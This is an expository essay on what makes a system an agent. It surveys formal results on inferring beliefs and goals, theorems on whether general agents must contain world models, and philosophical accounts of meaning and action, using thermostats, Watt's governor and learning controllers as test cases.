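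McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, answered a version of this question that considers only behaviour. Their observer interprets a system by imagining an environment with a condition for success. The interpretation fits if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. They found that every system has at least one interpretation that fits. A trivial example is an environment where success is certain whatever the system does, so all behaviour is equally good.

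They also asked when a system's behaviour can be interpreted as the only optimal one. This is possible for every deterministic system. For the dancers on a music box, the observer can imagine an environment in which a single wrong step would make success impossible for ever. It is not possible for a system that acts at random, because if tossing a coin to decide whether to turn on a heater is optimal, then always turning it on is just as good.

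This changes if the system has limited memory. Suppose a driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but the exits look the same and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Always turning off fails, and so does always driving on. Turning off with probability one half at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other memoryless rule does as well.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success, but if it failed, only action B would bring a first. Because a second success adds nothing, B is the best choice. The observer can explain this choice by attributing to the system the belief that the first step failed, although it probably succeeded.

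McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, conclude that their results cast doubt on whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems by behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do. The results rule out one definition, on which a system is an agent if some set of beliefs and goals fits it. They are a weaker objection to Dennett's view, which requires an interpretation that predicts efficiently. The environment invented for the music box has to specify every step of the dance, so it is no more efficient than a mechanical description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way yet to rank interpretations, and suspect that a ranking would have to consider limits on memory and computation.

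### From a necessary choice to an arbitrary one

Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They argue that each of the four conditions of agency can be applied only after someone has made a choice, and they call this set of four choices a reference frame.

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What belongs to the system | A stick may count as part of the person who is using it |
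| Source of action | Which variables go into the causal diagram | One diagram may contain an agent where another contains none |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always asks for 20 degrees could have that as its goal |
| Adjustment | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

The argument about goals draws on a standard result on inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome is worth the same, every action is optimal, so complete indifference fits any behaviour. Ruling out such interpretations requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

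This is a good argument that a choice is needed. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice "arbitrary". The conclusion follows if they mean only that the system alone does not determine the choice, but not if they mean that any choice is as good as any other.

Velocity shows the difference. A passenger who walks forward at 2 metres per second in a train moving at 30 has a speed of 2 relative to the carriage and 32 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and neither makes sense without a frame of reference. But physics also has laws that connect frames, so anyone who knows one figure and the speed of the train can calculate the other, and observers in both frames agree on how fast the passenger is catching up with a conductor ahead.

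A few connections of this kind already exist for agency. If an observer swaps the labels "agent" and "environment", plasticity and empowerment are swapped too. If the cheese is left out of the mouse's diagram, the mouse's position predictably takes the place of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its score for the distant one. A system that pursues an outcome next week must therefore also appear to pursue something tomorrow.

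Agency also differs from velocity in that the choice of frame is less arbitrary. Any steadily moving frame is equally good for the laws of motion, but some frames for agency are plainly worse than others. One example in the paper by Abel and colleagues is a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. That description predicts nothing that physics does not already predict. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well the frames predict or explain, in which case evidence could count against a choice. The choice would still depend on what someone wants to predict, and a doctor and a physicist may reasonably want different things from a description of the same body.

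The need for a frame also does not mean that the verdict always changes with the frame. On whether a system is the source of its actions, for example, Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible choices of frame give different verdicts in some cases. A person might still be an agent under every sensible frame, and a container of gas under none. That would give some support to the view that agency must be objective, at least in clear cases.

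Abel and colleagues left a mathematical theory of frames to later work, and no general one appears to have been published. The closest is probably *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which defines an agent relative to several explicit choices, including what counts as outside, which features count as objects and how far ahead to look. Given these choices, an agent must be able to stay within safe limits, keep a stable identity and have some influence on what happens outside it. The definition combines self-maintenance with empowerment, but its comparisons don't carry over to an observer who makes different choices.

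## Whether capable machines must have a world model

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a machine contains a model of its surroundings. This looks more like a question of fact than whether the machine is an agent, since someone could in principle open it and look. Some hold that any machine able to pursue many different goals needs a model that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Others hold that a well-built control loop can do without one, because it can get the information it needs directly from the world.

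People use the term "world model" loosely, which makes the dispute harder to follow. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that they apply it to simulators, video generators and even policies, which may contain a model implicitly. The two sides disagree only about whether capable machines must have information that predicts the effects of actions.

### Using the world as its own model

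Many early robots built a map from camera images, planned a route on it, and then followed the route. They were slow, and the plan went out of date if anything moved in the meantime. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT whose slogan was that the world is its own best model, left out the map. He built robots from layers of simple control loops, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly.

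Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from people's desks. One loop drove it towards things that looked like tables, and another turned it to face things shaped like cans. The arm reached out whenever the robot was standing still, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Each loop responded to a change that another had made in the world, and the loops did not send each other messages. If a person put a can in the robot's hand, the hand closed and the arm drew back, as if the robot had found the can itself.

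The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One of them has a light sensor and a wheel on each side, and each sensor speeds up the opposite wheel. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns left and speeds toward the lamp. If each sensor instead speeds up the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away. The two vehicles differ only in their wiring, though an onlooker might call the first aggressive and the second timid.

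The philosopher Tim van Gelder based a more general argument on the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady when its load changes. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

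In 1995 van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target speed, calculates a correction and then moves the valve. The governor has no such sequence of steps. The engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms affect each other at the same time, and a pair of equations describes both effects. Van Gelder argued that saying the angle represents the speed adds nothing to this explanation. He suggested that minds might work in a similar way.

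The philosopher William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* and other work that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. If someone lifted the arms by hand, the valve would close and the engine would slow down as though it had been running too fast, which supports his view. Bechtel also thought that van Gelder's approach differs from the rest of cognitive science more in its style of explanation than in its treatment of representation, and that the two styles are compatible.

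Even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents only the engine's present speed, not what the engine will do if the valve opens further. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) constructs such a predictive model for the governor and shows that the governor's movements can be described as reducing the model's prediction errors. But the model is part of the observer's description, and no separate part of the governor corresponds to it. On Bechtel's view, the governor therefore does its job well with a representation but no world model.

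### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that supports the view that capable agents must have a world model. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always observes the present state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. They define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities with a limited error.

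The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain simple goals together in a fixed order or offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest chain. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

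The theorem states that such an agent's policy determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and goals 51 steps deep, the error limit is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 if the agent always achieves the best possible chance of success. If the failure rate is 50%, the limit rises only to √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% reveals P to within 0.10 if its goals are 501 steps deep.

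The proof describes how to extract the model by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to recover this figure from the agent. The agent can succeed in either of two ways:

- It turns left first, then presses the button five times, and the door opens at most k times.
- It turns right first, then presses the button five times, and the door opens more than k times.

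The first turn commits the agent to one of the two outcomes, so it shows which one the agent's policy favours.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Right |
| 1 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | Right |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | Right |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at k = 4. The method subtracts one half from k and divides by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of 3.5/5, or 70%. The estimate matches exactly by luck, because any probability between about 69% and 87% would produce the same switch. More presses narrow this range. Each press adds two steps to the goal, one to reach and press the button and one for the result, so a goal with 25 presses and the first turn is 51 steps deep.

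An agent that sometimes fails still switches, but it may do so at a different k. With a failure rate of one half, it may choose any option at least half as likely as the alternative. It could therefore turn left as early as k = 3, where the chances are 47% and 53%, but not at k = 2. If it did so at k = 3, the estimate would be 50%, which is poor but still informative.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the button worked only 1% of the time, an estimate drawn from an agent that was perfect on goals 51 steps deep could still be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent with a limited horizon therefore doesn't need an accurate model of everything that might happen.

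Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent concerned only with the next step put no limits on any single transition probability, even if the agent chooses optimally for every immediate goal. Suppose an agent is asked to have the door open at the next step, and it presses the button instead of pulling the handle. If this choice is optimal, the button is at least as likely to work as the handle, but both might work 1% of the time, or both 99%.

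Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after the shortest training to 0.034 after the longest. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average.

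These agents were a convenient test because each had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The extraction method had access only to their choices. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover an existing model, but the claim that agents trained without an explicit model also develop one depends on the theorem, not on the experiments.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven ability

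The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If an agent may choose at random, its failure rate has to be below one half for the result to hold. Otherwise it could toss a coin for every pair of goals and still have at least half the best possible chance of success, without revealing anything. Below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier goal whenever the difference is large enough. This guarantee is weaker than the original. In the earlier example with P = 0.5 and 25 tries, the largest possible error for an agent with no failures rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

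The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can wander at random until it happens to press the button the required number of times, so only its first choice requires information about the door. This works because the goals have no deadline and refer to the true states, so an agent can succeed without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that could not tell any states apart could be optimal without any information about the hidden world.

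Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. In the original proof, "at most k openings" covers many different sequences of successes and failures. An experimenter can instead ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of three openings in a row is 34%, the chance of a single failure is 30%, and the chance of four openings in a row is 24%. An optimal agent therefore prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings. From these two choices, the experimenter can infer that the probability of the door opening is between 68% and 72%.

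A more serious difficulty is that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if a non-optimal agent chooses its actions based only on the present state and its goal, no failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth. For example, an agent that completes one step 99% as often as an optimal agent would complete 100 such steps in a row only 37% as often. One therefore can't assume that an ordinary agent's failure rate stays the same as its goals get longer, and the original theorem relies on that assumption to derive arbitrarily accurate models.

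Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time, so an agent can pass for one and fail for another. In their test, the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With 25 tries and no failures, the error is at most 1/52, or about 0.02. But deciding whether the agent passes requires knowing the true probability, so the test checks an agent's information about a known environment and can't certify a model of an unknown one.

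### How much one optimal policy reveals

All these theorems require an agent that accepts many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked what follows if it has only one. In their setting, some states earn more reward than others, and a policy is a table that lists one action for each state. They proved that the best policy carries exactly

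n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions.

With m actions available in each of n states, there are mⁿ possible policy tables. Harwood and colleagues assume complete ignorance at the start, with all transition probabilities equally likely. Every table then has the same chance of being the best, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state produces an equally likely environment whose best table has those two actions swapped. Learning which table is best therefore provides log₂(mⁿ) bits. A table of this size can hold no more than that, so every bit of an optimal policy is information about the environment.

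For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, but a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities, so one policy conveys very little of a complete model. It also doesn't necessarily limit any single probability, since it may show only which action is best in each state, as the choice between the button and the handle did. The theorem applies only to optimal policies and treats all actions alike at the start.

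The linkage in Watt's governor closes the steam valve when the engine runs too fast. This works only because more steam makes the engine go faster, so anyone who studied the linkage and assumed that it worked could infer that fact. A device that succeeds at a single task can thus contain information about the effects of actions, though far less than a general agent needs.

### What an agent has to remember

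An agent that can't observe everything may have to remember what it has seen. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies this using an agent that receives a history of observations and actions, then bets on whether some event will follow if it takes certain further actions. The agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. Nayebi requires only low average regret, which is more realistic than limiting regret on every goal, and allows the agent to bet at random.

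If an event has a probability of 75%, an agent with a regret of 10% bets on the wrong side 15% of the time. If an agent's memory is the same after two histories, but the event has a probability of 75% after one and 25% after the other, the agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average regret is at least one third. An agent with lower average regret must therefore have a different memory after each history.

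These bets reveal less than the choices about the door. An agent that always picks the likelier side behaves the same way whether an event has a probability of 60% or 90%. Nayebi proved that even perfect answers to all such bets do not in general determine the probabilities. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. If the agent prefers the event to a 65% lottery but prefers a 75% lottery to the event, its choices show that the probability is around 70%.

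Nayebi proved that transition probabilities alone, however accurate, do not in general establish what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent presses the button and the door stays shut. Knowing how often the button and the handle each work is not enough to determine whether pulling the handle would have opened the door that time.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar theorem on trained neural networks. It proves that if two environments call for different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with a different memory in each. In the paper's test environment, ForkWorld, a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In half of the cases, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped,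 which the agent can discover only by trying one of them.

A network without memory reached the right end in 19% of runs. That was less than the 50% it could get by always picking a direction, because it often dithered at the fork or went back down the corridor. Networks with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of runs, and a simple network that was told which controls were in force succeeded every time.

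The researchers then trained a probe to tell from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance for any network that had not been told. After the agents had tried one arm and returned, the probe was still right only 50% of the time for the network without memory, but 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory, which had therefore stored the fact they need according to the theorem.

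Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its memory and its action. For one of the networks with memory, the error rate was 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For another, it was 28% compared with 48%. The predictions were useful but far from perfect. The theorem behind this second test assumes that memory is good enough to estimate the value of certain extra goals. That assumption is close to the conclusion, because the value of each of those goals is itself a prediction about the next step.

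### Containing a model and using one

Most of the two sides' examples are compatible. The governor holds one speed, Braitenberg's vehicle reacts to light, and Herbert collects cans. None of them can accept a new goal with several steps. The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that are competent at many such goals, so a machine that succeeds at a single task is not a counterexample. The theorem does count against the stronger hope that Brooks's approach could produce fully general agents that contain no information about how the world works. But Brooks objected mainly to explicit, detailed representations, and the theorem doesn't show that agents need those.

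The kind of goal matters as well as the number of goals. In the extraction method, the agent has to commit to a choice before it touches the button. An agent that could press the button a few times before choosing would not need to start with any information about the door. It could use the world itself as the model, as Brooks recommended, although it would have to remember the results, as the networks in ForkWorld did. A predictive model becomes necessary when an agent has to make a good choice before it can try things out, for instance because a mistake would be fatal.

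The theorem also does not show how the agent works internally. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, an agent could look up the right action for every goal in an enormous table. An experimenter could recover the door's probability from that table even though no part of the agent predicted anything.

No real agent could store such a table. By Cifuentes's formula, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has roughly 2^10,200 goals of depth 51, even if each offers only two alternatives. An agent that handles a large share of them must work out its answers from something far more compact. This is plausibly a shared set of predictions, but that is an inference from limited storage and not part of the proof.

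*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which other agents work, cites the theorem as establishing that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". That is a fair summary, but the theorem gives little reason to build a separate simulator. If a capable agent's policy already contains the information in a world model, only experiments can show whether adding an explicit model improves the policy.

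To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to examine its internal activity. Probes alone can't show this, so researchers also alter the activity and check whether behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues cite work in which a network trained on the moves of a board game represented the position on the board. This is good evidence of a representation, but only of the present state, like the angle of the governor's arms. They also cite a 2025 study by Thomas Bush and co-workers, which is more relevant because it found signs of planning in an agent trained without an explicit model.

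Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because anyone who expects an agent to respond sensibly to a change in its model has already assumed that the agent has one. The risk seems manageable if the experimenter observes the agent's responses across many tasks instead of assuming them.

For the agent at the door, a decisive experiment would start by finding the activity that encodes how often the button works. The experimenter would change the encoded figure from 70% to 10% without changing the agent's goal or observations. An agent that consults a model should then change its behaviour in every task that depends on the door. It should take the long way round, bet on the door staying shut and allow more time for deliveries, but behave as before in other tasks. If each of these changes needed a separate edit, the information would be spread over many habits, and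 only the experimenter who combined them would have a model.

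## Whether a thermostat is an agent

A thermostat is a good case for comparing the five accounts because nobody disputes how it works, so disagreements about whether it is an agent are about what agency requires. The verdicts below are for the simplest kind, which turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it isn't.

| Account of agency | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback toward a goal | Yes | It acts on the difference between the room's temperature and the reference value |
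| Control through a model | Probably not | No part of it stores information about how the room responds to heating |
| Influence over the future | Only if influence means capacity | Its fixed rule adds no information about later readings, and if capacity counts, the room is an agent too |
| Self-maintenance | No | Nothing it does helps to keep it in existence |
| A way of describing a system | It depends | Its goal and its mechanical rule are about equally easy to state |

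Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would adapt to a change in what its actions do. By this definition, an installed thermostat is not an agent on its own, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room. It is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat.

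Most people's intuition is that a thermostat is not an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which scores systems feature by feature, gives the thermostat partial credit for sensing the effects of its own switching, but places it below the minimum for an agent because it "carries a setpoint and little else".

It is harder to say what a thermostat lacks that an agent has. The main candidates are adaptation, meaning and responsiveness to reasons. Two other controllers help test these. One is a learning thermostat, which learns by trial and error when to start heating so that the house is warm at seven in the morning. The other is a neural network that learned to heat a building the same way, but whose weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) no longer change.

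### Rules that change with use

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that a thermostat merely reacts. They sort systems into three classes by what each system does to incoming information.

A Class I system has no memory, and its output is its input multiplied by some factor, plus noise:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t).

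Here I is the input, R the output and ε the noise. The factor α may drift over time but never depends on the input, so anyone who knows α can work out the input from the output, apart from the noise. A Class II system applies a fixed rule T, which may use a memory of past inputs and may alter the input beyond recovery:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).

In a Class III system, the rule itself changes with the system's output:

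Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

where G is the way the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class is not enough to make a system one.

They simulated an example of each class. The Class I example was a "thermostatic switch". The Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The Class III example was a memristor that also uses slow averages of its recent activity to adjust the strength and offset of its input.

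| System | Output plotted against input | Strength of response | Delay behind the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch | Two fixed settings | Constant | None |
| Memristor | The same loop in every cycle | Settles to a constant | Small and steady |
| Adaptive memristor | A loop that gradually shifts | Rises as the input speeds up | Grows over time |

The measurements clearly separate the three devices, but the simulated thermostat has no thermometer. A regular timer switches it between two values of α, regardless of the input. A real thermostat switches in response to temperature, and its input can't be determined from its output, since "on" could mean 12 degrees or 17. A real thermostat therefore belongs in Class II under the definitions, and Kagan and colleagues include thresholds among the rules a Class II system can apply.

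They also list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II. Engineers call a controller bang-bang if it is always either fully on or fully off, so the term applies to both. The distinction could be kept by using "Bang Bang" only for thermostats with two thresholds. A thermostat that turns on below 19 degrees and off above 21 needs one bit of memory, because at 20 degrees it stays on if it was on and off if it was off.

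The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more, because agency is supposed to depend on it. Suppose a thermostat lowers its threshold by 0.1 degrees after every step with the heater on and raises it by 0.1 degrees after every step with the heater off. Its rule now changes with its output, as the Class III equations require. The threshold will end up following the room's temperature, and the heater will run about half the time in any weather. Kagan and colleagues can place this useless device in Class III without calling it an agent, since they claim only a necessary condition for agency. But one can equally say that the device always follows the same rule, which is to compare the temperature with a stored number and then adjust that number by 0.1. On that description, the threshold is memory and the device is in Class II.

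The same applies to their own examples. They count the ordinary memristor's rule as fixed because its equations and constants stay the same while its internal state changes. The adaptive memristor's equations and constants also stay the same. The only difference is that it has extra internal states, which change more slowly. This difference is real, but it is one of speed. Even the ordinary memristor's response changes at first, so it would look adaptive if measured for a short enough time.

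Kagan and colleagues object to frame-dependence, the view that a system is an agent only relative to some choice of description, because it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Their objection is weakened because their classes also need such a choice: someone has to decide what counts as the rule and what counts as memory. A better answer to the worry is that once someone has made that decision, whether the rule changes is a matter of fact. Dung defends goals in a similar way in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Like Dennett, he holds that attributing a goal picks out an objective pattern in a system's behaviour.

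The learning thermostat is in Class III by the equations. Kagan and colleagues write that even a thermostat that "dynamically adjusts a threshold" stays in Class I, but they presumably mean one whose threshold changes for outside reasons. The network with fixed weights seems to fail the test for Class III. Yet Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, in that class without requiring the weights to keep changing. Such a network can respond differently to the same temperature after a cold night and after a warm one. Whether its rule has changed or it has only stored information about the night again depends on how one describes it.

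### Indication and error

Another objection is that the temperature means nothing to a thermostat. The philosopher Fred Dretske started from Shannon's theory and tried to explain what it would take for a physical state to mean something. Shannon measured how much information a channel conveys on average. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) points out that one can average the amount of information in two messages, but not what they are about.

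Under Dretske's definition, a single signal carries the information that the room is cold if the probability that the room is cold is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. He later called this relation indication. The yes/no sensor that errs 11% of the time conveys half a bit per reading by Shannon's measure, but its "yes" never indicates that the room is cold.

Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes that fact certain, because with a lower threshold information could be lost in copying. Suppose 90% were enough. If a signal makes a fact 91% likely, and a copy makes that signal 91% likely, the copy may make the fact only about 83% likely. Each step would meet the threshold, but the two together would not. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's work, objects that some error remains in any observation, whatever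 one does to remove it. Dretske's answer was to treat certain conditions as fixed. A fuel gauge indicates that there is petrol in the tank as long as its spring is sound, and nobody counts the chance of a broken spring as noise. He admitted that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, so his account also depends on an observer's choice.

Indication can't be false, because a state that occurs when the room is warm doesn't indicate that the room is cold. Dretske therefore used learning to explain how beliefs can be false. A child who learns to recognise birds develops an internal state whose function is to indicate birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state has occurred without performing its function, and the child has made a mistake.

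In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske used the same idea to define action. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with the thermostat in his house. When the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the fall triggers the heater. The fall turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of how somebody wired the house. Dretske called the wiring a structuring cause. In an animal, learning can set up the connection. A bird pecks at red pellets, finds them good to eat, and develops a link between seeing red pellets and pecking. The link forms because the bird's visual state indicates red pellets, so what the state indicates helps to explain the pecking. For Dretske, that makes the state a belief and the pecking an action.

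A thermostat has a state that indicates cold and causes heating, but a designer connected that state to the heating. Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or design made the connection. One reply is that thermostats and plants would be agents if learning were not required, but this only repeats the intuition that the theory should explain. A somewhat better reply is that a system that learns depends less on what its designer knew.

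Ludwig also objects that we readily explain people's behaviour by their beliefs without asking how they learned anything, and would do so even for someone who had existed for only five minutes. Ludwig's second objection is that, on Dretske's account, a state gets its meaning by coming to cause a certain behaviour, so the meaning comes too late to explain why the state causes that behaviour. The explanation is instead that the state used to indicate something. This objection seems right, but it counts more against Dretske's theory of how beliefs explain behaviour than against his distinction between the bird and the thermostat, since learning shaped only the bird.

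It is also doubtful whether learning makes error possible, as Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics*. If the child's state responds to aeroplanes now, it would probably have responded to them during the lessons, had any flown past. In that case the state only ever indicated "bird or aeroplane", and the child has not made a mistake.

### Meaning from use

Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this problem by basing a signal's meaning on how a system uses it. *Teleosemantics* explains her approach with the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. A call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive, so the first call means a leopard, the second an eagle and the third a snake. A monkey that gives the leopard call at a shadow has made an error, however often that happens.

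Millikan's theory also explains why a signal can be about something it doesn't directly measure. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north. Dretske's approach suggests that the magnets indicate north, which is of no use to a bacterium. But as *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explains, the magnets are there because they lead the bacteria away from oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to them. On Millikan's theory, the magnets therefore represent the direction away from oxygen.

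Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, describes misrepresentation as a central problem for theories of this kind. Her own theory handles random mistakes well but has more difficulty with systematic ones. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured, so that everyone's experience of colour is wrong in the same way every time. She argues that neither Dretske's theory nor Millikan's can easily allow for this.

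If design counts as a source of functions, the thermostat's reading has a meaning on Millikan's approach. The heater uses the reading, and turning on serves the heater's purpose only if the room is cold, so the reading means that the room is cold. If someone puts an ice pack on the sensor in a warm room, the thermostat misrepresents the room as cold. The learning thermostat and the fixed network have meaningful states for the same reason, so meaning in this sense doesn't distinguish them from the simple thermostat. Dretske's stricter requirement excludes the simple thermostat but not the other two, because learning connected their readings to their outputs.

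### Learning what leads to what

Dretske's requirement also counts some unlikely systems as agents. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) discusses AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet guessed the category of each image, and a program then used the right answer to adjust the network's weights. AlexNet developed an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, and the pattern came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet thus meets Dretske's conditions, but it seems odd to call it an agent, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

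Butlin proposes that an agent must learn to act for the sake of later results. AlexNet, an image classifier, couldn't learn to do this because its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, a program's actions affect what it observes later, so it can learn to do this.

One common method keeps an estimate of how much total reward will follow each action. After an action, the program compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The difference is

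reward + γ × (new situation's estimate) − old estimate,

where γ again discounts later rewards. The program then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure.

Suppose the learning thermostat gets a reward of −1 for the fuel it uses when it starts the heating at five in the morning, 10 if the house is warm at seven, and 0 if the house is cold. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and estimates that move halfway toward each new target, the first three early starts go as follows.

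| Early starts so far | Estimate for starting at five | Estimate for a warm house at seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 8.75 |

After one try, the thermostat assigns a low value to starting the heating early, because its estimate reflects only the cost of the fuel. Such programs occasionally repeat an action with a low estimated value, so the thermostat can try starting early again. From then on, the value of the warm house spreads back to the action that led to it. The thermostat ends up starting the heating early because of what follows two hours later, so it is an agent by Butlin's definition.

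On Butlin's view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after the learning stops, so a trained network with fixed weights is still an agent. He considers the alternative view that only a system that can still learn is an agent, but he prefers to judge a system by how it came to produce its outputs.

Engineers could train a second network to copy the first one's responses, in the same way that AlexNet learned to label images. Awkwardly, the copy would not be an agent by Butlin's definition, although it would heat the building in exactly the same way. He accepts this, and also that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. A system's history helps explain why it behaves as it does, but it doesn't help predict what the system will do next if its present workings are already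 known, so for that purpose the original and the copy are the same kind of thing.

Butlin also denied that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their next inputs. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, so this argument no longer applies to the most capable models.

### Acting for reasons

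Philosophers of action usually require more of an agent than learning. If a person opens a window because she wants fresh air and thinks opening it will help, she acts for a reason. According to Ludwig, that reason explains why she opened the window and shows what, from her point of view, counted in favor of doing so.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* applies the same pattern to a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it so, and closes the switch. But a person's belief can lead to different actions, depending on what else she believes and wants. Someone who believes that you have insulted her may reply in kind, plot revenge or do nothing. Ludwig uses this example against Dretske, whose theory ties a belief to one kind of behaviour. The thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold, by contrast, has only one possible effect, and can't combine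 with a wish to save fuel or with the news that everyone has gone out.

Suppose the family starts leaving the house at six. The learning thermostat will go on heating from five until enough unrewarded mornings have lowered its estimates, even if someone tells it about the new schedule. A controller that predicts what each action will lead to, and values those outcomes separately, could change its behavior as soon as it was told. Psychologists test animals for a similar ability by making a familiar reward worthless. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agents. By that standard, this learning thermostat is not an agent, and the fixed network is one only if it makes such predictions, which would not require its weights to change.

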